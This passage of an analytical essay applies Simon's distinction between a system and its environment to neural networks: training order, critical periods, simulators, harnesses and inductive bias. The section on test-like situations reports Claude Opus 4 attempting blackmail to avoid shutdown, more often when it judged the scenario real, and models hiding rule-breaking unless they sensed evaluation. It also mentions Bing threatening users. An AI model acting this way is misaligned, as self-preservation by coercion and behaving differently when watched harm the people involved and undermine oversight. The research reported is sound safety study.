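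Belrose and colleagues found a related pattern in Pythia, a family of language models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. They generated two kinds of nonsense text, one in which each token was drawn according to how common it was, and one in which each token depended only on the token before. The models' loss on both kinds reached a low point between about 64 and 256 training steps, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. The rise makes sense if the models' predictions had begun to rely on structure that the nonsense lacked. Belrose and colleagues attribute the later fall to in-context learning, since a model can infer the statistics of a nonsense text from its earlier tokens. The random seed, which determines details such as the starting weights, had very little effect on these curves.

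Biderman and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that are consistent with this. In one, language models' predictions matched the frequencies of single tokens very early in training, then of pairs, then of triples. In the other, a small part of the network learned the frequencies of pairs early on.

Such regularities help to predict what a half-trained network will do, but they are weaker evidence that a finished network carries traces of its past. The image networks lost most of their early sensitivity. If every run follows much the same order, the data and the learning procedure may explain that order without the history of any particular network. Researchers cannot yet derive the order in every case. OpenFold, a network that predicts protein shapes, seems to learn spatial dimensions one after another, and Biderman and colleagues list as an open problem whether existing theory could have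 predicted this.

### Early deficits that last

If surgeons remove a child's cataract too late, the child may never see well with that eye. Biologists call the period in which such a deficit does permanent harm a *critical period*, and usually explain it by chemical changes in the maturing brain. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found something similar in artificial networks, which have no such chemistry.

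Achille and colleagues imitated cataracts by shrinking CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again, which destroys fine detail. They trained each network on these blurred images for some number of epochs and then on clear ones for 160 more, so that it trained on as many clear images as a control network that was never given blurred ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error rate was up to three times the control's. When they blurred the images for only 40 epochs and varied when the blur began, it did most harm near epoch 30 and little or none late in training.

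The kind of deficit mattered as well. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the category labels had no lasting effect. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them, although noise contains no information about the pictures. Achille and colleagues explain that the network learns nothing about images from noise, but learns from blurred images that images have no fine detail.

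The researchers found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with a constant step size, although the critical period lasted longer. A simpler possible explanation for the original result is that the network could no longer change quickly enough to recover, because the training procedure reduced the step size by 3% each epoch, leaving it at about 16% of its original value after 60 epochs. They also found critical periods in other architectures. Their statement that no amount of further training would help goes beyond these experiments, because the main ones allowed only 160 further epochs.

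*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reproduced the effect in networks simple enough to analyze mathematically, and found that it depends mainly on the depth of the network and the structure of the data. Defenders of the combined view may be able to use this result to derive the lasting harm from the task and the architecture, if they treat the sequence of training data as part of the task.

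An early deficit can also affect a network's internal workings more than its performance. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) describes networks with two image sensors, one of which supplied blurred images at first. After another 180 epochs with both sensors clear, the networks still made less use of the sensor that had been blurred. Their accuracy fell less than this would suggest because they could rely on the other sensor, so ordinary accuracy tests would understate the effect of the early blur.

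### An ability that fades

A network can also lose an ability while its training loss continues to improve. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers to label handwritten characters. Each training example contained eight labeled characters, followed by a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. But each class always had the same label, so the network could also memorize the label for each of the 1,600 classes and ignore the first eight characters.

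Singh and colleagues tested which method a network used by giving it sequences with two classes of character, labeled 0 and 1 at random. Memorized labels could not help, so only a network that used the context could do better than 50%. Accuracy on this test rose early in training and later declined, while the training loss kept falling. On a second test, in which the context contained no matching character, accuracy slowly rose, which indicates that memorized labels were replacing in-context learning. An earlier study of the same setup stopped after 500,000 steps and missed the decline, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

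Singh and colleagues suggest that memorizing eventually gives a lower loss than in-context learning because attention never picks out a match perfectly. In-context learning faded more slowly in wider networks, which fits their proposal that the two methods compete for space inside the network. A moderate penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the fading, at least for as long as they trained the networks. Fading was also slower when there were more classes, and when some classes were much more common than others. Language has both features, and they think this may be why nobody had reported such fading in large language models, though they did not test those models.

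This result partly supports the historical view, because two networks with the same task and architecture can behave differently if training stops at different times. But it also suggests that the early method has no lasting effect. The ability faded in both runs with the main settings and at every depth the researchers tried, as if the task and the learner together determined the outcome of training.

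### Whether further training erases the past

Defenders of the other views can therefore reply that historical effects are temporary, and that with enough further training, the task and the machine's limits will explain the behavior that remains. The networks that recovered from training on upside-down images support this reply, as does the fading of in-context learning. The lasting effects of blur and of the early penalty on selectivity count against it.

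For language models, *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives the reply some support. Pythia models trained on the same text, either in random order or in one of three orders based on linguistic difficulty, all passed through the same sequence of phases but spent different amounts of time in each. Random order made the late stages less stable in smaller models, but the difference narrowed in larger ones. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that changing only the order of the data preserved the broad pattern of which kinds of text contributed to learning at each stage. Order may have mattered slightly more than the starting weights. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) found that larger models also converge faster across random seeds. But two networks can go through similar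 phases and still differ in their final behavior.

*Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on six datasets in succession and found that their order left a trace that further training did not remove. Probes distinguished items in the first dataset from items in the last with more than 90% accuracy for synthetic data and about 80% for natural data. After 30 more epochs of training on all six datasets mixed together, accuracy fell to about 63% and 60%, still well above chance. Most of the decline came in the first few epochs, which suggests that a few more epochs at the end would not have erased the trace. However, a probe cannot show whether the model's behavior depends on the trace.

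The order of training data also affects what language models memorize. Pythia's developers predicted that a model would be more likely to memorize text that appeared later in training. Their first experiments found no effect of order, but Biderman and colleagues report that later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction. Models gradually forget earlier text unless they are trained on it again, so the finished model depends more on text from late in training. Most of the Pythia models' training text appeared only about once, so even if the effects of order would eventually fade, training ended before that had much chance to happen.

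A direct test would start several networks from the same weights and give them the same data in different orders, some sorted and some shuffled. All of them would then train on the same shuffled data, with a constant step size, until the loss stopped falling. The shuffled runs would show how much networks differ because of chance differences in order. If the sorted runs differed no more than the shuffled runs did, both in loss and in behavior on unfamiliar inputs, the reply would be right for those networks. None of the experiments above meets all these conditions. For example, the control network never saw the blurred images, so the networks being compared did not receive the same data.

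It would be hard to know when to stop training. The networks that Singh and colleagues trained labeled their training examples perfectly while the loss was still falling and in-context learning was still fading. Researchers would therefore need to measure the differences repeatedly and check whether they were still shrinking. If a difference remained, they could compare the losses. A sorted run that ended with a higher loss would be stuck at a local optimum. If the losses were equal but the networks behaved differently, their training histories would have determined which of the equally good solutions each network reached.

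## What counts as the environment of a language model

Two networks trained on the same text in different orders have the same environment only if "environment" means the text regardless of its order. This difficulty affects the whole comparison between task and structure, because we must decide where a network ends before we can say how much of its behavior comes from outside it. Simon also needed such a boundary, and he put it in different places for different purposes.

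### Where Simon drew the line

In his chapter on economics, Simon considers an entrepreneur who wants to maximize profit. In a footnote, he draws the line between the inner and outer environments at "the skin of the entrepreneur" rather than at the boundary of the firm. The factory then belongs to the outer environment and the entrepreneur's brain to the inner one. He adds that computers may assist the brain, so the inner environment can include some equipment outside the skin. This boundary suits the question of how much to produce. The entrepreneur faces a curve relating cost to output and another relating income to sales, and the factory matters only because it affects the cost curve.

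In psychology, Simon moved the boundary between organism and environment inside the head. People can store a great deal of information in memory, which he preferred to treat "less as part of the organism than as part of the environment". The organism then consists of the mechanisms that retrieve and manipulate this information, which have a few limits, such as the small capacity of short-term memory. Someone solving the puzzle DONALD + GERALD therefore adapts both to the puzzle on the page and to the arithmetic and strategies in their own memory.

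Philip Agre and Ian Horswill's *Lifeworld Analysis* accepts part of this approach. It agrees that a task should be described by the differences that matter to a particular agent, so two agents with different senses or possible actions have different task environments, even in the same room with the same goal. But it objects that Newell and Simon carried the blurred line between agent and environment into their theory of how the mind is built. Newell and Simon were often unclear about whether problem solving happens wholly in the mind or through dealings with the physical world. This makes little difference in chess, where a player can simulate the moves mentally, but it matters a great deal when actions have uncertain outcomes, because the agent has to look at what happened.

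Agre and Horswill also point out that agents often leave information in the world instead of remembering it. A cook who can look in the bowl doesn't need to remember whether the eggs are broken. Early AI researchers treated memory inside the agent and useful traces outside it as much the same thing, and Agre and Horswill acknowledge that this is often convenient for analysis.

Proponents of the extended mind move the boundary outward. They hold that things outside the body, such as a notebook, can be part of a person's thinking, and according to *Models of Environment* (2016), Simon's ant became a classic example for them. Simon put even biological memory outside the boundary, so his ant can support opposite ways of dividing a system from its surroundings. *Situatedness and Embodiment of Computational Systems* (Miłkowski, 2017) credits Simon's work in particular with recognizing the environment's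 role in explaining computational systems.

### The training text as environment

If the training distribution is the outer environment, the weights are the product of adaptation to it. If the training data is the beach in Simon's parable, the ant's walk takes place during training, and the irregular path to be explained is the trained model. The model's behavior after training is not part of the walk.

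The best evidence for this choice is behavior that fits the training text better than it fits the present situation. One example is the effect of output probability on performance in cipher tasks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives another, a hypothetical dialogue system whose weights were fixed before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, and which cannot consult websites or find out the date. Asked for the current champions, it names France, who won in 2018. That answer was correct in the world the training text described.

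This boundary is useful for comparing models, since different networks trained on similar text may make similar errors. It cannot explain why one model behaves differently on two occasions, because the training text and the weights are the same both times. For example, the imagined system would probably have named Argentina if the user had pasted in a report of the 2022 final.

### The prompt as environment

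Another way to apply Simon's account is to treat the trained model as a fixed creature and its prompt as the beach. This view owes much to the writer Janus, who proposed in 2022 that a language model trained only to predict text (a *base model*) is a *simulator*. The laws of physics determine how any situation develops without favoring anything in it. A language model similarly continues whatever text it receives, and the characters in that text may have goals that the model as a whole lacks. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators*, a later discussion, describes the idea as still influential among people who study base models.

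*Janus Simulators* retells an anecdote that shows the appeal of this view. A user asked a model a question and got a stupid answer. The user then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the question, and got a smart one. On the simulator account, the model had been continuing a text about the question the first time, and many such texts contain bad answers. One exchange proves little, but the explanation has a simple mathematical form:

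P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(role | prompt) × P(answer | role, prompt)

The sum is over the roles that might fit the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a bare question the model gives 10% probability to an expert's reply and 90% to a casual poster's. The expert is right 90% of the time and the poster 20%, so the model is right 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27% of the time. Suppose the prompt then describes the speaker as brilliant, in words 30 times as likely to come before an expert's reply as before a poster's. The odds on the expert rise from 1:9 to 30:9, a probability of about 77%, and the model is right about 74% of the time. The prompt raised accuracy without changing any weights, but it did so only by shifting probability between roles. The training text had already determined which roles were available and how each would answer.

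Shanahan and colleagues develop the same idea as a theory of role-play. To turn a base model into a dialogue system, a developer puts it in a program that alternates its text with the user's, and begins the prompt with a description of a character and some sample conversation. The most plausible continuation is whatever that character would say next. As the conversation grows, it adds to the original description or overwrites it, so a user can draw the system into a different role. Shanahan and colleagues use this theory to explain why Microsoft's Bing search engine threatened some users and told others it loved them in early 2023. Stories of rejected lovers and rogue machines are common in the training text, and the conversations had begun to resemble them.

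Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to illustrate how much depends on the prompt. A person playing the game chooses an object and then answers questions about it. A dialogue system with no hidden notes keeps its answers consistent with its previous ones but has not settled on an object. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the system will sometimes name a different object that also fits every answer. The system's only record of the game is the visible text. Shanahan and colleagues note that a hidden monologue recording the chosen object would easily remove this weakness.

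This example also affects where to draw the line between the creature and its environment. The same prompt and weights gave two different replies because the system draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Shanahan and colleagues therefore count the sampling procedure, and a suitable user interface, as part of the simulator. They describe the simulator's behavior and take no position on whether the network represents the possible characters internally.

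Experiments with misleading examples test the prompt's influence more directly. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues gave models prompts in which the labels on the examples were reversed, so that a favorable film review might be labeled "negative". Small models largely ignored the reversal and kept labeling new reviews by the ordinary meaning of the words, as learned in training. Large models could adapt to the prompt and follow the reversed labels. The same prompt can therefore be a different task environment for two models, as we would expect from Agre and Horswill's account of task environments.

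Treating the prompt as a language model's whole environment would leave some of its errors unexplained. For example, GPT-4 decoded a word as "changed" even though the prompt determined that the answer was "chanted", because it was biased toward words that are more likely in text.

Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to base models. Commercial chatbots raise a further problem, because developers give them a friendly manner partly by writing instructions into the prompt and partly by fine-tuning. If the prompt is the environment, the instructions are outside the model and the effects of fine-tuning are inside it, even if a user could never tell which of them produced a given reply. The boundary between model and environment then depends on which method the developer chose.

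The simulator view also fits Simon's ant imperfectly. A model that can simulate many characters is far more complicated than an ant with a few simple rules, and its behavior in response to a short prompt can be much more complex than the prompt. The prompt therefore can't account for all of that complexity. One can attribute the rest to the training text, but only by counting that text as part of the environment, and this boundary had left it out.

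### The harness

Many language models now work inside a *harness*, the software that feeds a model its context, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The harness can greatly affect how well a model performs. In September 2026, the organization ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of unfamiliar games divided into levels. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores on the same games, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The higher score also cost less to obtain, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

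The harnesses differ mainly in what they let the model keep. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness carries forward notes the model selects as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. Preserved reasoning resembles the hidden monologue that would let a dialogue system commit to an object in a game of twenty questions.

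Longer reasoning does not explain the result. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. In the 167 cases where the model solved the same game at the same reasoning setting in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast.

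An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model solved all six levels of a game with two settings turned on, one that retains reasoning and one that compacts the conversation. No leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the game's first level. OpenAI chose that example, so it may exaggerate the typical effect, but the scores for Astra come from ARC Prize's own tests.

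Confusion about the boundary soon affected public comparisons. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, likewise presents 99.9% as the model's score. A comparison should use the same harness for both. On the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, a lead of about 55 points instead of 92.

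Whether the harness belongs to the inner or the outer environment depends on the question. If the question is what the trained weights can do, the harness should count as part of the outer environment. The two scores then come from the same weights in two environments, like the same ant crossing two beaches. A company deciding whether to buy the product will get the weights and harness together, so for that purpose the two scores belong to two different machines. The notes are especially hard to classify. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned the rules of unfamiliar games into compact logical statements and invented its own shorthand. Such notes lie outside the weights, but the model wrote them and then has to adapt to them. This makes them more like the cook's broken eggs than Simon's beach, which was there before the ant arrived.

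### Situations that look like tests

A deployment setting also includes the people who use a model and whatever the model can detect about their purposes. Researchers usually test a model to predict what it will do elsewhere. This assumes that the test and the real situation are similar for the model, but results from 2025 gave reason to doubt that they are.

In one of Anthropic's experiments on what it called agentic misalignment, Claude Opus 4 handled e-mail for a fictional company. It learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers asked it to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. The difference is large, but the researchers had not assigned the two beliefs at random, so some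 other feature of the model's reasoning in a given run might have affected both its judgment about the situation and its decision about blackmail.

Apollo Research and OpenAI addressed this weakness in a study of training against covert behavior, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. They changed what the models' written reasoning said about being evaluated. Covert behavior became less common when the reasoning showed awareness of evaluation and more common when it didn't, which is evidence that the awareness itself had an effect. The written reasoning may still show only part of what influences a model.

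A test meant to copy a workplace exactly may match it in every respect the experimenter thought to check. If the model can still detect a difference, the test and the workplace are different task environments for it. Researchers who design such tests therefore need, in practice, to follow Agre and Horswill's principle of describing an environment by the differences that matter to the agent. To do so, they have to find out what the model can detect, which requires some knowledge of its inner environment.

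### Training in simulated workplaces

When a network learns to predict existing text, its outputs do not affect what it reads next, because the text is already written. Reinforcement learning on practical tasks makes training resemble use in this respect, since the model's outputs affect its later inputs in both. For instance, developers can have a model repair a program by reading files, changing them and running commands, and then test the repair automatically. If the model deletes a file early on, the file is missing later. The training distribution therefore depends partly on the model's own actions, as the ant's view of the beach depends on where it has walked.

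Such training brings the candidates for the outer environment closer together. The weights adapt to the harness that developers use in training, and its instructions and tool outputs are the kind of prompt the model will receive in use. A task-based explanation of such a model has to describe these simulated workplaces as well as the original text. McCoy and colleagues left instruction training out of their analysis because it was brief, but that reason weakens as developers invest more in later stages. OpenAI lists reinforcement learning among its major investments for Astra, alongside training on text.

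An important difference still remains between simulated and real workplaces, which is that a simulated one exists to produce a score, whereas much of what happens in a real one is never checked automatically. A model can adapt well to being scored without adapting equally well to serving customers. Better simulation would reduce superficial differences, such as implausible names in the e-mails, but the work would still be scored. Researchers can test whether a model learns to respond to this difference by giving it the same job with and without signs that its work will be checked.

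### Whether memory makes Simon's thesis empty

Most of an educated adult's complexity is in memory. A critic may say that if memory counts as environment, the person who remains is bound to be simple, and behavior is bound to reflect the environment. Simon's thesis would then be true by definition, and no experiment with people or networks could support it.

Simon's account of chess memory provides an answer. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. Masters could put back 20 or more pieces almost without error, while weak players got hardly any right. But when the same number of pieces were placed at random, masters did only slightly better than weak players. Simon concluded that masters recognized familiar relations among pieces, such as a castled king with its usual defenders, and could treat each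 relation as one chunk, and that they had no special gift for visual images.

If chess masters had remembered random boards as accurately as real ones, the difference between players would have come from their inner equipment, and counting memory as part of the environment would not have helped Simon. His thesis can therefore still be tested after memory is counted this way. It implies that the same few limits apply to people whatever they have stored, and that these limits and the stored material are together enough to explain what people do.

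The reply that memory is part of the environment is less convincing for a trained network, because the same weights store information and process it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, for example, it used a feature for sums in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. That feature is both a remembered fact and a step in the procedure. If everything a network has learned counts as memory, the inner environment is little more than the architecture, and every circuit that mechanistic researchers find belongs to the environment. Simon's claim would then hold only because the meaning of "environment" had changed.

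Liu and colleagues compared two orbit-predicting networks that reached different solutions because one could use more earlier positions than the other. Calling both solutions parts of the environment would wrongly attribute that difference to the data.

Memory can reasonably count as environment when someone can read it and change it separately from the system that uses it. Prompts, databases and files of readable notes meet this condition. Weights mostly do not, and neither does preserved reasoning that only the provider's software can read. A version of the chess experiment could test the role of notes by having two models play the same games with each other's notes. If each model then played about as well as the one that wrote the notes, the difference in performance would come mostly from the notes. If the scores hardly changed, it would come mostly from the weights. Private shorthand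 would make the results harder to interpret, so the experimenters would also need a version with notes in plain language.

### Choosing a boundary

The boundary between a language model and its environment should follow from the comparison that a question implies. Whatever stays the same across the cases compared belongs to the model, and whatever the investigator varies or wants to predict from belongs to the environment.

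| Question | Inner environment | Outer environment |
|---|---|---|
| What would this kind of network learn from different data? | architecture and training procedure | training data and objective |
| Why did this model behave differently on two occasions? | trained weights and sampling procedure | everything in the prompt |
| How will this product perform in a particular workplace? | weights, sampling procedure and harness | users, files, websites and other agents |

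The weights appear in neither column of the first row because they are the result to be explained. In the second row they are fixed, and their origin no longer affects the answer. So a defender of task-based explanation and a defender of the simulator view can seem to disagree when they are answering different questions. They disagree about a fact only if they expect different results from the same comparison.

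Experiments can show that the boundary has been drawn in the wrong place. If a score is due to a model's weights and the harness only measures it, changing the harness while keeping the weights should make little difference. Astra's scores differed by 37 points, so the explanation has to include the harness, on one side of the boundary or the other. Because sampling is random, the investigator should repeat the runs under each condition and compare how often each outcome occurs.

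A second sign of error is that nobody can describe the outer environment without first examining the system. An account that counts a network's learned procedures as environment has this fault, because a researcher would have to trace the circuits to learn what the environment was. Test recognition is a milder case, because an investigator can describe both the test and the workplace from outside. To find out whether they are the same environment for the model, though, the investigator has to vary one cue at a time and watch how the model behaves. If removing a cue changes what the model does, that cue belongs in the description of the outer environment, even if the test's designers didn't intend to include it.

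## What decides behavior when the training task leaves it open

Many rules can fit the same training examples, as both stored sums and column addition do. For a very small problem, we can count the rules that fit.

Suppose a network receives seven bits and has to answer 0 or 1. There are 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possible inputs. A rule gives an answer for each input, so there are 2<sup>128</sup> possible rules. If the network learns the right answers to 64 of the inputs, the data don't constrain its answers to the other 64, leaving 2<sup>64</sup> rules that fit, or about 18 billion billion. For any input outside the training data, half of these rules give 0 and half give 1, so a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better on new inputs than tossing a coin.

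Trained networks usually do much better than that, so something must favor some of the rules over others. Whatever does so is the network's *inductive bias*. We can express it as a prior P(*f*), the probability that the learner would produce the rule *f* before it has any data. After training on a set of examples S, the probability of a rule that fits them is

P(*f* | S) = P(*f*) / (sum of P(*g*) over all rules *g* that fit S)

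and the probability of every other rule is zero. The data eliminate rules but do not change the relative chances of the ones that survive.

Suppose only four rules fit the training data, and their shortest descriptions take 3, 6, 6 and 8 bits. If the learner's prior is proportional to 2<sup>−length</sup>, their weights are 1/8, 1/64, 1/64 and 1/256. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 78%, 10%, 10% and 2%. A learner that weighted each rule by 2<sup>length</sup> instead would end up with the longest rule about 65% of the time from the same data. Someone who knew only the training task could therefore list the four rules but could not predict which one the learner would end up with.

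### A preference for simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated this prior for a small network with seven input bits. They set its weights at random, recorded its answers to all 128 inputs, and repeated this up to 10 billion times to find how often each function (each complete set of answers) appeared. Some functions appeared very often, though the same one would almost never have appeared twice if all had been equally likely. They estimated that the probabilities ranged over 39 orders of magnitude.

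The common functions were simple, in the sense that a compression program could shorten their list of 128 answers a great deal. This fits a general mathematical bound,

P(*f*) ≤ 2<sup>−*a*K(*f*) + *b*</sup>

where K(*f*) is the estimated complexity of the function and the constants *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on *f*. The bound allows a simple function to be rare, but a complex one cannot be common. Because the weights were random, the bias did not come from training. It bears on trained networks only if training finds the functions that fit the data about as often as random weights would, which Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed as an approximation.

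Nobody had been able to change this bias much, so some other property of networks might have explained their success. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened this preference for simple functions in one type of network by spreading the initial weights over a wider range. They trained networks with strong and weak preferences on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the rest. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each rule the networks had to learn. The networks with the weaker preference made many more errors when the correct rule was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

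The size of this difference is surprising, because even with the weaker preference, the simplest functions were about 10<sup>25</sup> times as probable as the average one. Mingard and colleagues explain the result by the number of functions of complexity K, which grows roughly as 2<sup>K</sup>. If each has a prior of 2<sup>−K</sup>, the two factors cancel, and the learner is about equally likely to arrive at any level of complexity. If the prior were only 2<sup>−K/2</sup>, the functions of complexity 100 would together be about a trillion times as probable as those of complexity 20. The example with four rules doesn't show this effect because it includes so few long rules.

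*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, a 2023 preprint of the study, also predicted how complex the learned functions would be. The prediction was the prior, measured with random weights, multiplied by a term for how well functions of each complexity fit the data. It matched the main trends in networks trained in the usual way. The calculation was too large to do for standard image collections, but a wider spread of initial weights again reduced accuracy on them.

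Mingard and colleagues try to explain why large networks generalize at all, but not why one good network generalizes better than another. They accept that the training procedure may add other biases, and think recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably depends on biases well beyond simplicity. A preference for simplicity can also do harm. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably uses superficial features that are reliable only in the training context.

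### Word order or sentence structure

It is also not obvious which of two rules is simpler for a given network. In a well-known example, two rules can turn "The dog will bark" into "Will the dog bark?" One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results only on more complicated sentences. From "The dog that can swim will bark", the first rule produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?", and the second produces the correct "Will the dog that can swim bark?"

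In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks on questions that fitted both rules and then examined how the networks generalized. They did the same with a second task, which required changing a verb's tense. In the present tense, an English verb agrees with its subject, as in "the dogs near the cat bark", but a rule based on word order might make it agree with the nearest noun.

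Every architectural feature tested affected how the networks generalized, including features with no clear connection to sentence structure. LSTMs and GRUs, two related designs for networks that read a sentence one word at a time, had qualitatively different biases. Only an architecture organized as a tree, like the grammatical structure of a sentence, instead of as a sequence, consistently favored generalizations based on sentence structure on both tasks.

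This result helps explain why "networks prefer simple functions" is often too vague to predict behavior. "Take the first auxiliary" is a short instruction for a machine that processes words in order, but for one that processes a tree, the auxiliary of the main clause may be easier to find. The length of a rule's description depends on the operations available for describing it, and a network's architecture supplies those operations. Predicting behavior from simplicity therefore requires a measure of simplicity that suits the network and is chosen before observing how the network generalizes. These networks learned only the two tasks, so we can't infer from this result what a model trained on a large body of text would do.

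### Texture or shape

Image classification may leave a similar choice open, since both an animal's outline and its skin pattern can identify it in an ordinary photograph. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested people and ImageNet-trained classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another. People mainly used shape to identify the pictures, while the classifiers mainly used texture. For a cat with elephant skin, a standard ResNet-50 gave a probability of 63.9% to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% to black swan, leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat.

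They then trained the same architecture on a version of ImageNet in which every picture had an altered style, so that texture no longer reliably indicated the category. The network learned to classify by shape. The architecture therefore permits both solutions, and the training images can change which one the network learns. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), by Hermann and colleagues, supports the same conclusion, since it traced texture bias partly to how engineers alter training images.

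Training on the altered images does not establish that texture bias comes from the data alone, because a network that relied on texture would have made many errors on them. The result shows what happens when the training task rules out one solution, whereas inductive bias concerns the choice between solutions that both fit the task. For ordinary photographs, there are two possible explanations. Texture may predict the category slightly better than shape does, in which case the task is enough to explain the bias. Or the two may predict it equally well, and texture may be easier for the network to learn. To decide between these, researchers would have to construct images in which shape predicts the category exactly as well as texture does.

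### Equal in testing, unequal in use

The usual test of a network cannot reveal this kind of difference. Developers measure accuracy on data they set aside before training. These data come from the same distribution as the training data, so two rules that agree throughout that distribution get the same score.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They show that such models can behave very differently in use, with examples from fields including computer vision, medical imaging and language. Suppose a hospital trains the same network twice from different random starting weights, and both copies classify 95% of held-out images correctly. One copy relies mainly on a lesion's outline and the other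 on its color. When the hospital buys a camera that records colors differently, only the second copy becomes less accurate.

The two copies have the same architecture, data and objective, so these together need not determine what a network will do. A prior assigns probabilities to the rules that fit rather than selecting one. In the example with four rules, about 22% of training runs would end with a rule other than the most probable one. A theory of inductive bias should therefore predict how often each outcome occurs across many runs, and researchers cannot test it properly by training only one network.

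### Where a diffusion model's new images come from

The cases so far concern behavior on inputs that training did not cover. In image generation, the network's limits can explain the behavior that people value. Kamb and Ganguli developed the most detailed theory of this for *diffusion models*, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real images and have a network learn to remove it. To generate a new image, they start from pure noise and let the network clean it a little at a time. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin by asking what a network would do if it succeeded perfectly at this objective. Let *x* be the current noisy image and *y*<sub>i</sub> the training images. The number *a* falls from 1 for a clean image to 0 for pure noise, and √*a* *y*<sub>i</sub>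 is a faded copy of a training image. The ideal network moves *x* in the direction of higher probability, given by

Σ W<sub>i</sub> (√*a* *y*<sub>i</sub> − *x*) / (1 − *a*)

where W<sub>i</sub> is the probability that *x* started out as image *i* before the noise was added. Each faded training image pulls *x* toward itself, and the likelier origins pull harder.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two training images, and the squared distance from *x* is 10 to the first faded copy and 12 to the second. When the variance of the noise, 1 − *a*, is close to 1, the odds in favor of the first are about e<sup>1</sup>, or 2.7 to 1. At a variance of 0.1, the same distances give odds of e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000 to 1. *x* also keeps moving toward the likelier image, which makes that image likelier still, and ends as an exact copy of one training image. A network that met the training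 objective perfectly could produce only such copies, so any new image must come from a failure to meet that objective.

Kamb and Ganguli attribute the failure to two properties of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere in an image. The first is *locality*, which means that the network computes the change to each pixel from only a patch of the image around it. The second is *translation equivariance*, which means that if the input shifts, the output shifts in the same direction by the same amount. The change computed from a patch therefore doesn't depend on where the patch is in the image.

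They then derived the best possible network under each limit. A network with equivariance alone would produce only training images shifted to a new position. A network with locality alone compares the patch around each pixel with patches at the same place in the training images, so distant parts of the picture can end up resembling different training images. With both limits, a patch can resemble a training patch from any location. The result is a *patch mosaic*, in which each pixel has the color at the center of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

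Their simplest example has just two training images, one entirely black and one entirely white. An ideal network could produce only those two. A network that computes each pixel from the 3 × 3 patch around it can produce any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority color of its patch. A wide black stripe on a white background meets this condition, but a stripe one pixel wide doesn't, because six of the nine pixels in each patch centered on it are white. The number of pictures this network can produce grows exponentially with image size.

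To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained two types of convolutional network on four collections of small images, including handwritten digits and faces. They gave each network and the corresponding formula the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. The median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and the collection. The formula also reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages of generation the patches are less than about five pixels across, so one part of the picture can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere.

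This result strongly supports the combined view of task and limits, because it predicts individual images without any circuit tracing. But it requires measuring how large the patches are at each stage in the trained networks. One of the two architectures, the U-Net, allows a pixel to draw on the entire image, so the architecture alone can't explain why the trained network used only small areas in the later stages.

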